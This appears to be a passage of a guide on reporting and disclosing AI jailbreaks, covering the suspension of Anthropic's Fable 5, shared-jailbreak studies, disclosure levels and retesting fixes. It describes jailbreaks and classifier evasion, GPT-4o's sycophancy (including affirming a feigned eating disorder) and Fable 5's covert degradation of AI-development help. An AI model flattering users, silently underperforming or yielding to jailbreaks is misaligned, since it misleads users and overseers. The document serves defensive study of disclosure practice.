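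### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem

The government's main defence of the order is that Anthropic's own conduct led to it. On June 13, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave his account on X, based on conversations with people inside and outside government. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, he alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as not a serious risk and refused to fix it. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls. Officials also said Anthropic had known that the release would be the first test of the president's new executive order on AI.

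People close to Anthropic deny this. They told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic had also told the government several times about the planned release, and a source close to the company said officials had not objected.

Anthropic's June 12 statement supports part of each account. The company called the findings minor and the order a misunderstanding, so it probably did tell officials that the jailbreak was not serious. That is different from refusing to fix it, and no public record of the calls shows that Anthropic refused.

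By the time Amazon's report reached officials, other disputes had already damaged trust between the government and Anthropic. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had given more organisations access to its more powerful model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks denied that the earlier fights had anything to do with the order.

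### What weaker models could do

Anthropic gave other models the same code and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, even Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Even with Fable 5 suspended, people could therefore use other available models to do everything Amazon's report had shown it could do.

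Anthropic tested its own defence, but anyone with the report could check the result, and the government and Amazon both reviewed the evidence with the company. Anthropic had already made the comparison with GPT-5.5 by the evening of June 12. Such a comparison takes less than a day, so officials could have asked for one before they acted.

Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws that were easy to find, so weaker models would naturally find them too. The comparison therefore does not show whether the same method could get Fable 5 to find difficult flaws that no weaker model could, and officials had reason to worry that it might. Ruling this out would require trying the method on tasks that only Mythos 5 can complete. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-level models, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

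### The security experts' appeal

On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the order could slow the people who find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Stokel-Walker gives the example of Mozilla, which had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and later fixed them all.

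The number of signatures is good evidence that defenders valued the models, but weak evidence about whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report. Her own opinion about the danger should count for more, because she had read the report and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

Moussouris also argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence. She was too pessimistic about a fix, since Anthropic soon had a classifier that blocked the technique in nearly all cases. But she was largely right about the harm to defence, because the new classifier also produced more false positives.

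### The lifting of the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15, but the talks had stalled by the next day. On June 18, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) questioned the department's new use of its powers.

On June 26, Lutnick made the first concession by allowing Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases. Fable 5 stayed offline for longer, presumably because it was meant for the public.

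Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to an evaluation of the risks of diversion "now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained the new classifier. Anthropic said government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see what justified a shutdown.

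Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks. It set up a team to monitor its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports.

### A fast response without an agreed threshold

Few testers could get models taken down as quickly as Amazon did. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and the models were offline by Friday night. That speed would have been very valuable if the jailbreak had been giving criminals a new way to attack banks. The officials were also reasonably concerned. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards, and Amazon, as a major investor in Anthropic, had little financial reason to exaggerate a fault in them.

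However, the government had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model, and officials explained the decision in different ways. Lutnick's letter was about foreign military use. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set, which makes the model's capability the deciding factor. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. By that standard, two developers could receive identical jailbreak reports and be treated differently because one seemed to take the report more seriously.

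Anthropic would judge a jailbreak mainly by its uplift. It warned that applying the government's standard across the industry would halt essentially all new model releases, because every model is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak. The warning is exaggerated if the standard covers only models as capable as Mythos 5, but more models will reach that level.

Anthropic's position is better on the public evidence. A narrow jailbreak that reproduces what older models do openly does not justify suspending a product for everyone within a day. The government could have given Anthropic a few days to fix the technique and, in the meantime, tested whether it worked on harder tasks. If the tests had shown that it did, a rapid suspension would have been much easier to defend.

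The new severity scale could provide the missing threshold if governments agreed to use it, for example by reserving suspensions for the highest level. The June settlement set no such threshold. In the letter of June 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change".

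The people who reported the flaw also had no control over the result. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about every company's models, but the order covered only Anthropic's, and it is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls at all. Someone who reports a jailbreak to a government should therefore state how serious it seems, whether weaker models can do the same, which harder tasks nobody has tried, and what response they think is justified. Officials may ignore this advice, but without it they have to guess what response is justified, and the tester may disagree with their guess.

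It is best to send the developer an identical copy at the same time. On June 12, Anthropic was defending itself against a report that it believed, but did not know, was the basis for the order. That uncertainty must have made the argument with officials harder to resolve.

### Gold Eagle

The executive order that officials wanted to test on Fable 5 also created a government clearinghouse, but for software flaws. President Trump signed the order on June 2, ten days before the directive to Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) quotes its instruction to the treasury secretary to form the clearinghouse "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure". AI companies and others would use advanced models to look for flaws in important software. The software's makers would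 write patches, and operators of power grids, banks and similar systems would install them.

The government launched the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and CISA. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) states that the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws. Taking part was one of the promises Anthropic made on June 30.

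Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the government did not name the participating companies or explain how it would protect the sensitive information it collected. Mayer Brown adds that the government did not say how long participants would keep a flaw to themselves, or whether a software maker could warn its customers in the meantime. These details matter because a list of unpatched flaws in critical systems would be very useful to an attacker.

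In August, CISA and the Treasury added a reporting tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps validate them, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). Duplicates are likely to be a problem because many people now run similar models on the same software. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

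The government's launch announcement does not mention jailbreaks. Gold Eagle would have had little to do with Amazon's report even if it had been running in June, because the software flaws the report described were already known or had been planted by the researchers, leaving nothing new to patch. A tester who uses a jailbroken model to find an unknown flaw in real software should report the flaw to the software's maker, and possibly to CERT/CC or Gold Eagle, and should report the jailbreak to the model's developer and any other developers whose models it affects.

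## Publishing findings on social media

Many people who find a jailbreak post it on X instead of reporting it to a developer or an agency. Barton-Cooper and Gleave partly blame bug bounties, whose confidentiality agreements make testers choose between indefinite silence and a public post. A post can reach the developer, its customers and other testers within minutes, but it also reaches people who want to misuse the model.

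### What a public post does

Someone who gets one strange answer from a chatbot will probably ignore it, but if a few hundred people compare strange answers on social media, they may realise that the product has changed. Posting also puts pressure on the developer, because customers and journalists will ask about a public report, while a private one can go unanswered for months. Other people can repeat the test if the post includes the exact request, the model's version, the date and the number of tries.

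When the request is a working jailbreak, the same details help attackers. The website JailbreakChat, which ran from early 2023 to 2024, made jailbreaks very easy to find. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), people uploaded prompts, which appeared on the site after a brief check, and users voted them up or down based on whether they worked. The site listed the most popular prompts first, so an attacker could skip most of the testing.

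Social media also rewards exaggeration. "I broke the new model" will attract more readers than "the model gave a vague answer to 3 of 20 requests it should have refused", although the second post is far more useful. Widely shared posts can also get credit for events they didn't cause. 0DIN wrote that a viral jailbreak by Pliny the Liberator was the "proximate cause" of the government directive that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, but Anthropic traces the directive to the report by Amazon's researchers, which reached officials privately.

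### The GPT-4o flattery episode

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users noticed that the new version flattered them and agreed with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's tests had missed this fault. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

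Users posted examples. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. A more worrying example appears in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which recounts a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them. The user was testing the model, but someone who was really ill could have typed the same words.

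The behaviour also contradicted OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and people seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

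The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training. OpenAI thinks this added training signal probably made the model more agreeable. If people tend to approve of flattering answers, that bias would have inflated the test results as well as making the model worse.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore got a partial fix about two days after the rollout ended and a full one about two days after that.

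It's hard to tell how much of this speed was due to public posts. OpenAI says it was monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, so it might have noticed the problem anyway. But ratings had just misled the company, while people could explain in a post, in words, what was wrong with an answer that others had liked. OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up" in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

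Public attention probably improved OpenAI's explanation. On April 29, the company said little about the cause except that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called this first account "relatively thin". On May 2, OpenAI published the much longer account that describes the failed tests. Willison (2025) was delighted with it and compared it to a good report on a service outage. Someone who had reported the flattery privately probably wouldn't have got such a detailed answer.

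OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even if the measurements looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, and consider letting volunteers try some updates early. Finally, it promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update prominently because it expected few people to notice the difference, so users had to work out from each other's posts that the model had changed. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI announces its updates, but they have to rely on the company to learn whether a bad result has stopped a launch.

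### How jailbreaks spread and how long they last

The flattery posts gave attackers nothing to use. The risk of posting a jailbreak depends on how many people can use it and for how long. The best-known research on shared jailbreaks is now dated. Shen and colleagues studied prompts from ChatGPT's first year and identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) still cites that count.

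In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 different jailbreak prompts that people had shared between January and May 2025. They found 43% of them on the chat platform Discord, 31% on Reddit, 18% on the code-sharing site GitHub and the rest on security forums. They tested each prompt in 71 variations on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models produced harmful content in about 2% of the tests, clearly refused in 53% and gave partial or ambiguous answers in 45%.

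These results suggest that most shared jailbreaks work poorly, although an attacker who made 35 independent tries, each with a 2% chance of success, would still have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The 2% figure is uncertain. Some of the variations may have broken prompts that worked as posted, and the paper reports success rates of 11% to 17% for a subset of about 22,000 tests. These rates are hard to reconcile with the overall figure.

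Only 16.9% of the variations of the methods succeeded more than 2% of the time on both companies' models, so someone who posts that a jailbreak "works on AI chatbots" after trying it on one of them is probably exaggerating.

Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but their results are from a single period and so don't show how long a jailbreak lasts. The best evidence on this comes from cybercrime forums. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied 97,895 forum threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. Forum users had some early success jailbreaking mainstream chatbots, but became frustrated after late 2024 because methods were increasingly hard to find and usually worked for only "a week or a few days".

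Many of these users moved to open-weight models, where jailbreaks keep working. But Hughes and colleagues report that these models are generally slower and much less useful, and conclude that safeguards do make it harder for beginners to misuse models on a large scale.

Their figure of a week or less is based on forum posts, as they did not test the jailbreaks themselves. People whose jailbreaks still work have good reason not to post about them, so the forums may make jailbreaks look shorter-lived than they are. The study also leaves out organised crime groups and governments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks and that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use them to design explosives and plan attacks. A few determined groups may therefore get a great deal from jailbreaks even if most forum users get little.

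A jailbreak can also keep working on newer models. 0DIN found that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension of Fable 5 cut the last test short, so 11 is a minimum. 0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that old jailbreaks remain a threat, but its numbers mostly support Anthropic's claim that its safeguards have improved. Still, because some jailbreaks worked on the newer models, expecting the next model to fix a jailbreak is a weak reason for publishing the method in full.

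Researchers who publish new jailbreaks may create a different risk by giving ordinary users methods those users would never have invented. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) warn of this in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary chats in a collection of 2.2 million conversations and found that, by most measures, the attempts were hardly more complex. They conclude that ordinary users rarely get beyond a certain level of sophistication.

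The warning is sensible, but the data support it only weakly. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software rated the user's messages as toxic, and as a success if it rated the answers as toxic too. By this measure, a user and a chatbot swearing at each other would count as a successful jailbreak, but a polite conversation that produced instructions for a weapon might not. The study therefore provides little evidence about the skilled jailbreaks that matter most.

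### Pliny's decision to withhold a jailbreak

On July 24, 2026, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak but decided not to publish it, partly out of worry that doing so would lead to more model bans. The government had issued its directive against Fable 5 six weeks earlier. In June, by contrast, Pliny had publicised the disputed Fable 5 jailbreak with screenshots.

Testers usually withhold a jailbreak to keep it from attackers. Pliny worried instead about losing access to the models. That concern is reasonable, but if testers expect a government to withdraw a model whenever a jailbreak gets attention, those who depend on the model have a reason to hide its faults, even from users who should know about them.

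Some evidence suggested that the fear was exaggerated. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, it disclosed in the system card that the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. The US government had cleared the model the day before, so officials did not treat every universal jailbreak as grounds for a ban. Secrecy also wouldn't have prevented the June directive, which followed a private report. But a jailbreak that thousands of people were using might well have provoked a stronger reaction than one disclosed in a system card.

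No independent tester appears to have confirmed Pliny's claim, and Pliny does not appear to have released the method. Ten days after Pliny's claim, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't say who found it, so it doesn't confirm the claim. The claim is believable because Pliny has a long record of jailbreaks, but it is still weak evidence against any developer's safety claim.

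Testers who keep a method secret can make their claims more credible by showing it to a neutral witness. The security company Mindgard showed BBC journalists how a prompt got ChatGPT to produce gory and sexualised images, even though the prompt didn't ask for them. The BBC's report, which Capital FM carried as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, named the model as GPT-5.4 and described the images but left out the prompt. In July, an Axios reporter also reviewed the prompt, and Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes how Mindgard had got similar results from Grok.

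Keeping the prompt out of the news was a good decision. Mindgard told the BBC that slightly changed versions still worked on ChatGPT, and the jailbreak turned out to work on a second company's product. Readers couldn't repeat the test, but they had evidence besides Mindgard's own claim.

A tester can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the method. The code doesn't reveal the text, but if the tester publishes the method later, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text matches. This proves that the tester had the method by the date the hash was posted, but not that the method worked.

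### Four levels of publication

A tester can choose how much to reveal. The invented homework tutor Heron 3, which sometimes writes essays despite its maker's promise, shows what each level might look like:

- **Existence:** "Heron 3 can still write graded essays for pupils. I told Larkfield on March 2."
- **General kind:** "The method spreads the request over several messages."
- **Redacted evidence:** The tester posts the refusal and the finished essay with the tester's own messages blacked out, and says that the method worked in 6 of 20 conversations.
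- **Full method:** The tester posts the four messages.

Each level lets other people check more of the finding, but it also gives attackers more to use. The right level depends mainly on the kind of failure and whether the developer has fixed it.

| Finding | Before a fix | After a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in ordinary use | Full details, without private data or dangerous content | Full details, with the dates of the failure and the fix |
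| Narrow jailbreak | Existence and general kind; redacted evidence once the agreed deadline has passed | Full method if the uplift is low; otherwise redacted evidence |
| Universal jailbreak | Existence at most, after warning the developer | General kind and redacted evidence; full method only for affected developers and vetted researchers |

When a chatbot causes harm in ordinary use, there is usually no attack method to withhold. If it gives the wrong date for an election, the tester should immediately post the question, the answer and the correct date, because voters need this information and it doesn't help attackers. The main exception is when an ordinary question makes a chatbot leak private data, such as other customers' conversations. Publishing the question would expose more people, so the tester should treat the leak as a security flaw.

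Whether to publish a narrow jailbreak depends largely on uplift, meaning how much it helps someone cause harm. Heron's essays do little damage, so the tester could reasonably publish the four messages on May 31 even if Larkfield had done nothing. But a narrow jailbreak that helps an expert with the one missing step in building a weapon should be kept as secret as a universal one.

If researchers reveal that a universal jailbreak exists, attackers learn that searching for one is worthwhile. This adds little risk, since AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The benefit can be considerable if the developer is telling customers that nobody has found one. OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-5.6 is a good example of this level of detail. OpenAI reported what AISI had achieved and roughly how long it took, but not how AISI did it.

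Revealing a universal jailbreak is riskier than it seems. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many universal jailbreaks in two leading models were found by combining simple techniques that were already public. A skilled reader who learned which techniques to combine might need only an afternoon to rebuild the method. A tester should therefore wait for a fix before describing a universal jailbreak, and even then describe it only very broadly, for example by saying that it needs a long conversation.

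Publishing is safer after a fix, but a slightly changed version of the method may still work, as happened with Mindgard's prompt. Testers should try the method on the fixed product, if they are allowed to, before deciding what to publish.

Collecting jailbreaks that are already public can also add risk. A list that shows which of 198 prompts work best is more useful to an attacker than the same prompts scattered over Discord. To guard against this, Gasmi and colleagues planned to tell the affected companies within 48 hours if a prompt scored at least 80 out of 100 on their severity scale, and to publish nothing for 90 days. No prompt scored above 47. They think people keep the most dangerous jailbreaks private, which seems likely, although part of their score depends on a prompt's popularity, which is weak evidence of how dangerous it is.

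### Immediate full publication or coordinated disclosure

Some testers publish everything immediately. Their best argument is that private reporting often fails. While Barton-Cooper's report to xAI went unanswered, the company's customers and the public had no way of knowing about the danger. A public post with the full method would have been much harder to ignore, and anyone could have checked it.

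Another argument for full publication is that attackers may already know the method, which is quite plausible for jailbreaks that combine well-known techniques. If they do, secrecy mostly keeps the information from customers, who could otherwise switch products or restrict how they use the model.

A post that reveals a jailbreak can increase the number of people able to misuse the model much faster than the developer can respond. Suppose five attackers already know a jailbreak, and the developer would need 90 days to fix it after a private report. That makes 450 attacker-days of exposure. If a post teaches the method to another 495 people who want to misuse it, and public pressure gets it fixed in a week, the exposure is 3,500 attacker-days. Publication would reduce the exposure only if the developer fixed the flaw in less than a day.

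The numbers are invented, but the comparison holds more generally. Publishing a method reduces exposure only if it cuts the time to a fix by a larger factor than it increases the number of attackers. That could happen when the developer would otherwise do nothing. Without a fix, five attackers would take almost two years to reach 3,500 attacker-days. The calculation also treats every day of misuse as equally bad. That is wrong for weapons of mass destruction, because a single success could be a catastrophe. For those, almost no gain in speed would justify giving the method to hundreds more people.

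Hughes and colleagues found that jailbreaks last a week or less, while Anthropic took nearly three weeks to deploy a fix for the technique Amazon had reported privately. This difference doesn't establish that publication leads to faster fixes, because a public jailbreak may stop working when the developer blocks its exact wording, which is much easier than blocking the technique. A week is also plenty of time for an attacker who needs only one answer.

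The strongest argument against full publication is that testers rarely need to publish the attack method to put pressure on a developer. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update without anyone publishing an attack, and Mindgard got international coverage without showing readers its prompt. If a developer ignores a report, the tester can announce that the flaw exists, show the evidence to a journalist or an independent expert, and give the date the developer received the report. This tells customers most of what they need to know with very little help to attackers.

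Coordinated disclosure works only if testers are eventually free to publish, which the bug bounties' agreements don't guarantee. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that testers who feel badly treated may publish out of frustration, to get attention or to force a quick fix. They mention an independent researcher who recently made six Microsoft vulnerabilities public, as a reminder of what can happen when companies make legal threats or break promises. An embargo with a fixed end would give testers less reason to publish out of frustration.

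Immediate full publication is a good choice for harmless failures in ordinary use but a bad one for a serious jailbreak, even if the developer behaves badly. Misuse of the jailbreak would mostly hurt people other than those who ignored the report.

### When people are already being harmed

Waiting for a fix makes much less sense if a failure is already hurting people. If an AI agent is sending its users' private files to criminals, the users need to disconnect it immediately, whether or not the developer has answered. The tester should warn the developer and the public at the same time, or give the developer a few hours' notice first if it can stop the harm for all users at once.

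A useful warning names the product and version, describes what happens and who is at risk, and explains what users can do now. Users of the agent, for example, might need to revoke its access to their files and change their passwords. They don't need the attacker's instructions to do either, so the warning can omit those instructions even if some criminals already have them. It should also state what the tester doesn't know, such as how many users the attack has affected. An exaggerated warning may persuade people to abandon a product that was helping them, and they may not believe the next warning.

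Victims may not be users of the product. In December 2025, WIRED reported on people who exchanged tips on Reddit for getting Google's Gemini to make revealing pictures of women. The Star (2025) recounts that one user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another user replied with a fake image of her in one. The forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had over 200,000 followers, according to WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*.

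WIRED's reporters told Reddit about the posts before publishing their story, and Reddit removed the request and the image. Telling Reddit first protected the woman in the photo better, because thousands of readers could have gone looking for her picture after reading the story. Anyone reporting such a case should also avoid reposting the image, even to prove that it exists.

Reddit banned the whole forum that month. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that the notice cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the site, and not the sharing of jailbreaks. The ban broke up a large audience for new methods, but it probably didn't stop the sharing for long. Gasmi and colleagues had collected their Reddit prompts from three other forums and found even more on Discord.

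## Checking the developer's fix

When a developer announces that it has fixed a flaw, it is making a new safety claim, which outsiders can check in much the same way as the original. This time they already know a request that used to get a bad answer.

### What a developer can change

Developers mostly respond to reports in one of five ways:

| Fix | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Block one technique | A filter recognises the reported prompt | Other wordings may still work |
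| Retrain a classifier | Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier of July 2026 | Unfamiliar techniques may get through, and the classifier may block more harmless requests |
| Restrict a feature | X limits Grok's image editing to paying users | Those users can still misuse it, and other products may still offer it to everyone |
| Withdraw a model | OpenAI restores the previous GPT-4o | The flaw may return in a later version |
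| Correct the claim | Anthropic corrects a risk rating in Fable 5's system card | The model behaves as before |

A tester who repeats only the reported prompt can't tell whether the developer filtered that prompt or retrained a classifier, because the prompt stops working in both cases. The tester has to try other wordings to find out.

Correcting the claim is the easiest fix, and sometimes it is enough. If Larkfield, the fictional maker of the homework tutor Heron 3, changed "will not write graded essays" to "usually declines to write graded essays", the claim would become true even though Heron still wrote some. Changing only the claim would be reasonable for a fairly harmless flaw, but not for one that helps people build weapons.

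A developer can also take action against users. In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina user, accusing him of making sexual images of children with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that xAI was itself facing lawsuits that sought to hold it responsible. Suing users may deter some, but it doesn't change the model.

### How to retest

Suppose Larkfield tells the tester on April 12, 2027, that Heron no longer writes graded essays. The tester should first repeat the original four messages with the same kind of account and the same settings. One refusal would mean little, because the method had worked in only 6 of 20 conversations. If the method now fails in all 20 of 20 new conversations, Larkfield has almost certainly changed something. Twenty straight failures would happen less than once in a thousand times at the old success rate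 of 30%, and only about 4% of the time at 15%, the lowest plausible rate. But 20 failures are also compatible with a current success rate of up to 14%. The tester would need about 60 straight failures to bring that limit below 5%.

A colleague should repeat some of the tries from their own account. Larkfield may have restricted the tester's account after the report, which the tester could mistake for a fix.

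The tester should then try variants of the method. New attacks may break the developer's terms, so the two sides should agree beforehand on the kind and number of variants, for example ten rewordings of the four messages. The tester should keep the exact wording private until Larkfield says the fix is finished. Otherwise Larkfield could train Heron on those ten rewordings, and the test wouldn't show how Heron handles others.

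The harmless controls should be tasks the product is meant to do, such as explaining how to structure an essay. If Heron refused 1 of 50 such requests before the fix and 12 of 50 after it, the fix made the tutor noticeably less useful. Testers should send these requests when they first report a flaw, so that they have earlier results to compare with. Without earlier results, they can compare the product with another model. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside study of how often Fable 5 blocks harmless academic questions, used Opus 4.8 as its control model.

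The tester should also repeat the original case on every product that offers the model, including mobile apps, the developer interface and other companies' services, as far as their terms allow. For Heron, that includes the school apps that run on it.

Testers still need to know which model answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that before Fable 5's suspension, even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting Fable 5 or a weaker model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a retest on such tasks would test the fallback model, Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5.

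A good result can also go out of date. According to the false-positive study, Fable 5's classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic loosened its biology classifier in August to help legitimate researchers, but any loosening could reopen an old flaw. Testers should therefore repeat the original case after each new version or announced change.

### Fable 5's new cybersecurity classifier

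Fable 5 came back on July 1 with the new classifier. Anthropic says that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique that Amazon's researchers reported, but it did not say how many cases it tried or what counted as a case. The definition of a case matters because the researchers needed several steps to get what they wanted. Suppose a case is a whole session of five steps, and blocking any one of them ends the session. A classifier that caught each step only 60% of the time would then stop about 99% of sessions (1 − 0.4^5). An attacker who could retry blocked steps would succeed far more often than 1% of the time.

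Even a very high block rate on one technique is weak evidence that a classifier blocks others. Attackers can choose their method, so if a classifier blocks 99% of attempts with the Amazon technique but only 20% with another, they will use the other one. Anthropic also wrote that the classifier "targets and blocks the behavior described in the report", which would cover other ways of getting the same behaviour, but it gave no percentage for that broader claim. Measuring it would require techniques that Anthropic hadn't used in training.

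The 99% figure can't establish that the new classifier works against many techniques, though it may well do so. FAR.AI's July test is better evidence about other techniques, because its testers looked for any reliable jailbreak in Fable 5 and found none.

Anthropic did not say how many more false positives the new classifier causes in routine coding and debugging. Outsiders would struggle to work this out, because the model had been public for only three days before the suspension and few people are likely to have saved suitable results from the old classifier. Programmers can still measure how often the current classifier interrupts them and compare later versions with it.

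The government testers were from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic said they found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong." The wording is Anthropic's, and the company gave no test results. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, wrote that the researchers had "described" the new safeguards that way, which makes the phrase sound like a quotation from CAISI.

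The assessment still has some value, because CAISI is independent of Anthropic and the Commerce Department would probably not have lifted its controls if its own testers had thought the fix was useless. But the testers apparently praised both the old and new safeguards, so their opinion doesn't show that the new ones are better. Anthropic has promised to give the government the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, so that officials can test them independently. Publishing the results, without the attack methods, would make this promise much more useful to everyone else.

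### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development

In June, users had already forced Anthropic to correct the safeguard that silently weakened Fable 5's help with developing frontier models. Willison (2026) quotes the system card passage that caused the trouble. That passage lists building training systems for such models as an example of the affected work.

Anthropic had disclosed the practice, but only in one paragraph of a 319-page document, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Even someone who had read that paragraph couldn't tell whether a particular answer had been weakened. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

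Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that the safeguard would avoid helping the people most willing to break that rule. Keeping the safeguard secret makes some sense, because a rule-breaker who sees a block can try another wording. But a wrongly flagged researcher might unknowingly build on bad code or publish misleading test results. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called a model that silently becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

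Late on Wednesday, June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, and the developer interface would return a reason for the refusal. The restriction remained. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals.

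This correction is hard to check. Seeing a notice proves that the notices work, but a tester who sees none can't be sure that Anthropic has removed every hidden limit. A random sample would hardly help, because if 0.03% of requests are affected, a sample of 1,000 has about a 74% chance of including none of them. A better test would be to send tasks of the restricted kind to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. If Fable 5, normally the stronger model, did clearly worse without showing a notice, the tester would have good reason to suspect a hidden limit.

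### Grok's sexualised images of real people

xAI's chatbot Grok has a public account on X, where users could ask it to alter a photo and it would post the result for everyone to see. On December 31, 2025, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests to undress other people soared. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

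Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised:

- **The New York Times** used two AI models to classify 525,000 images from January 1 to 7, and people checked a selection. It conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised images of women.
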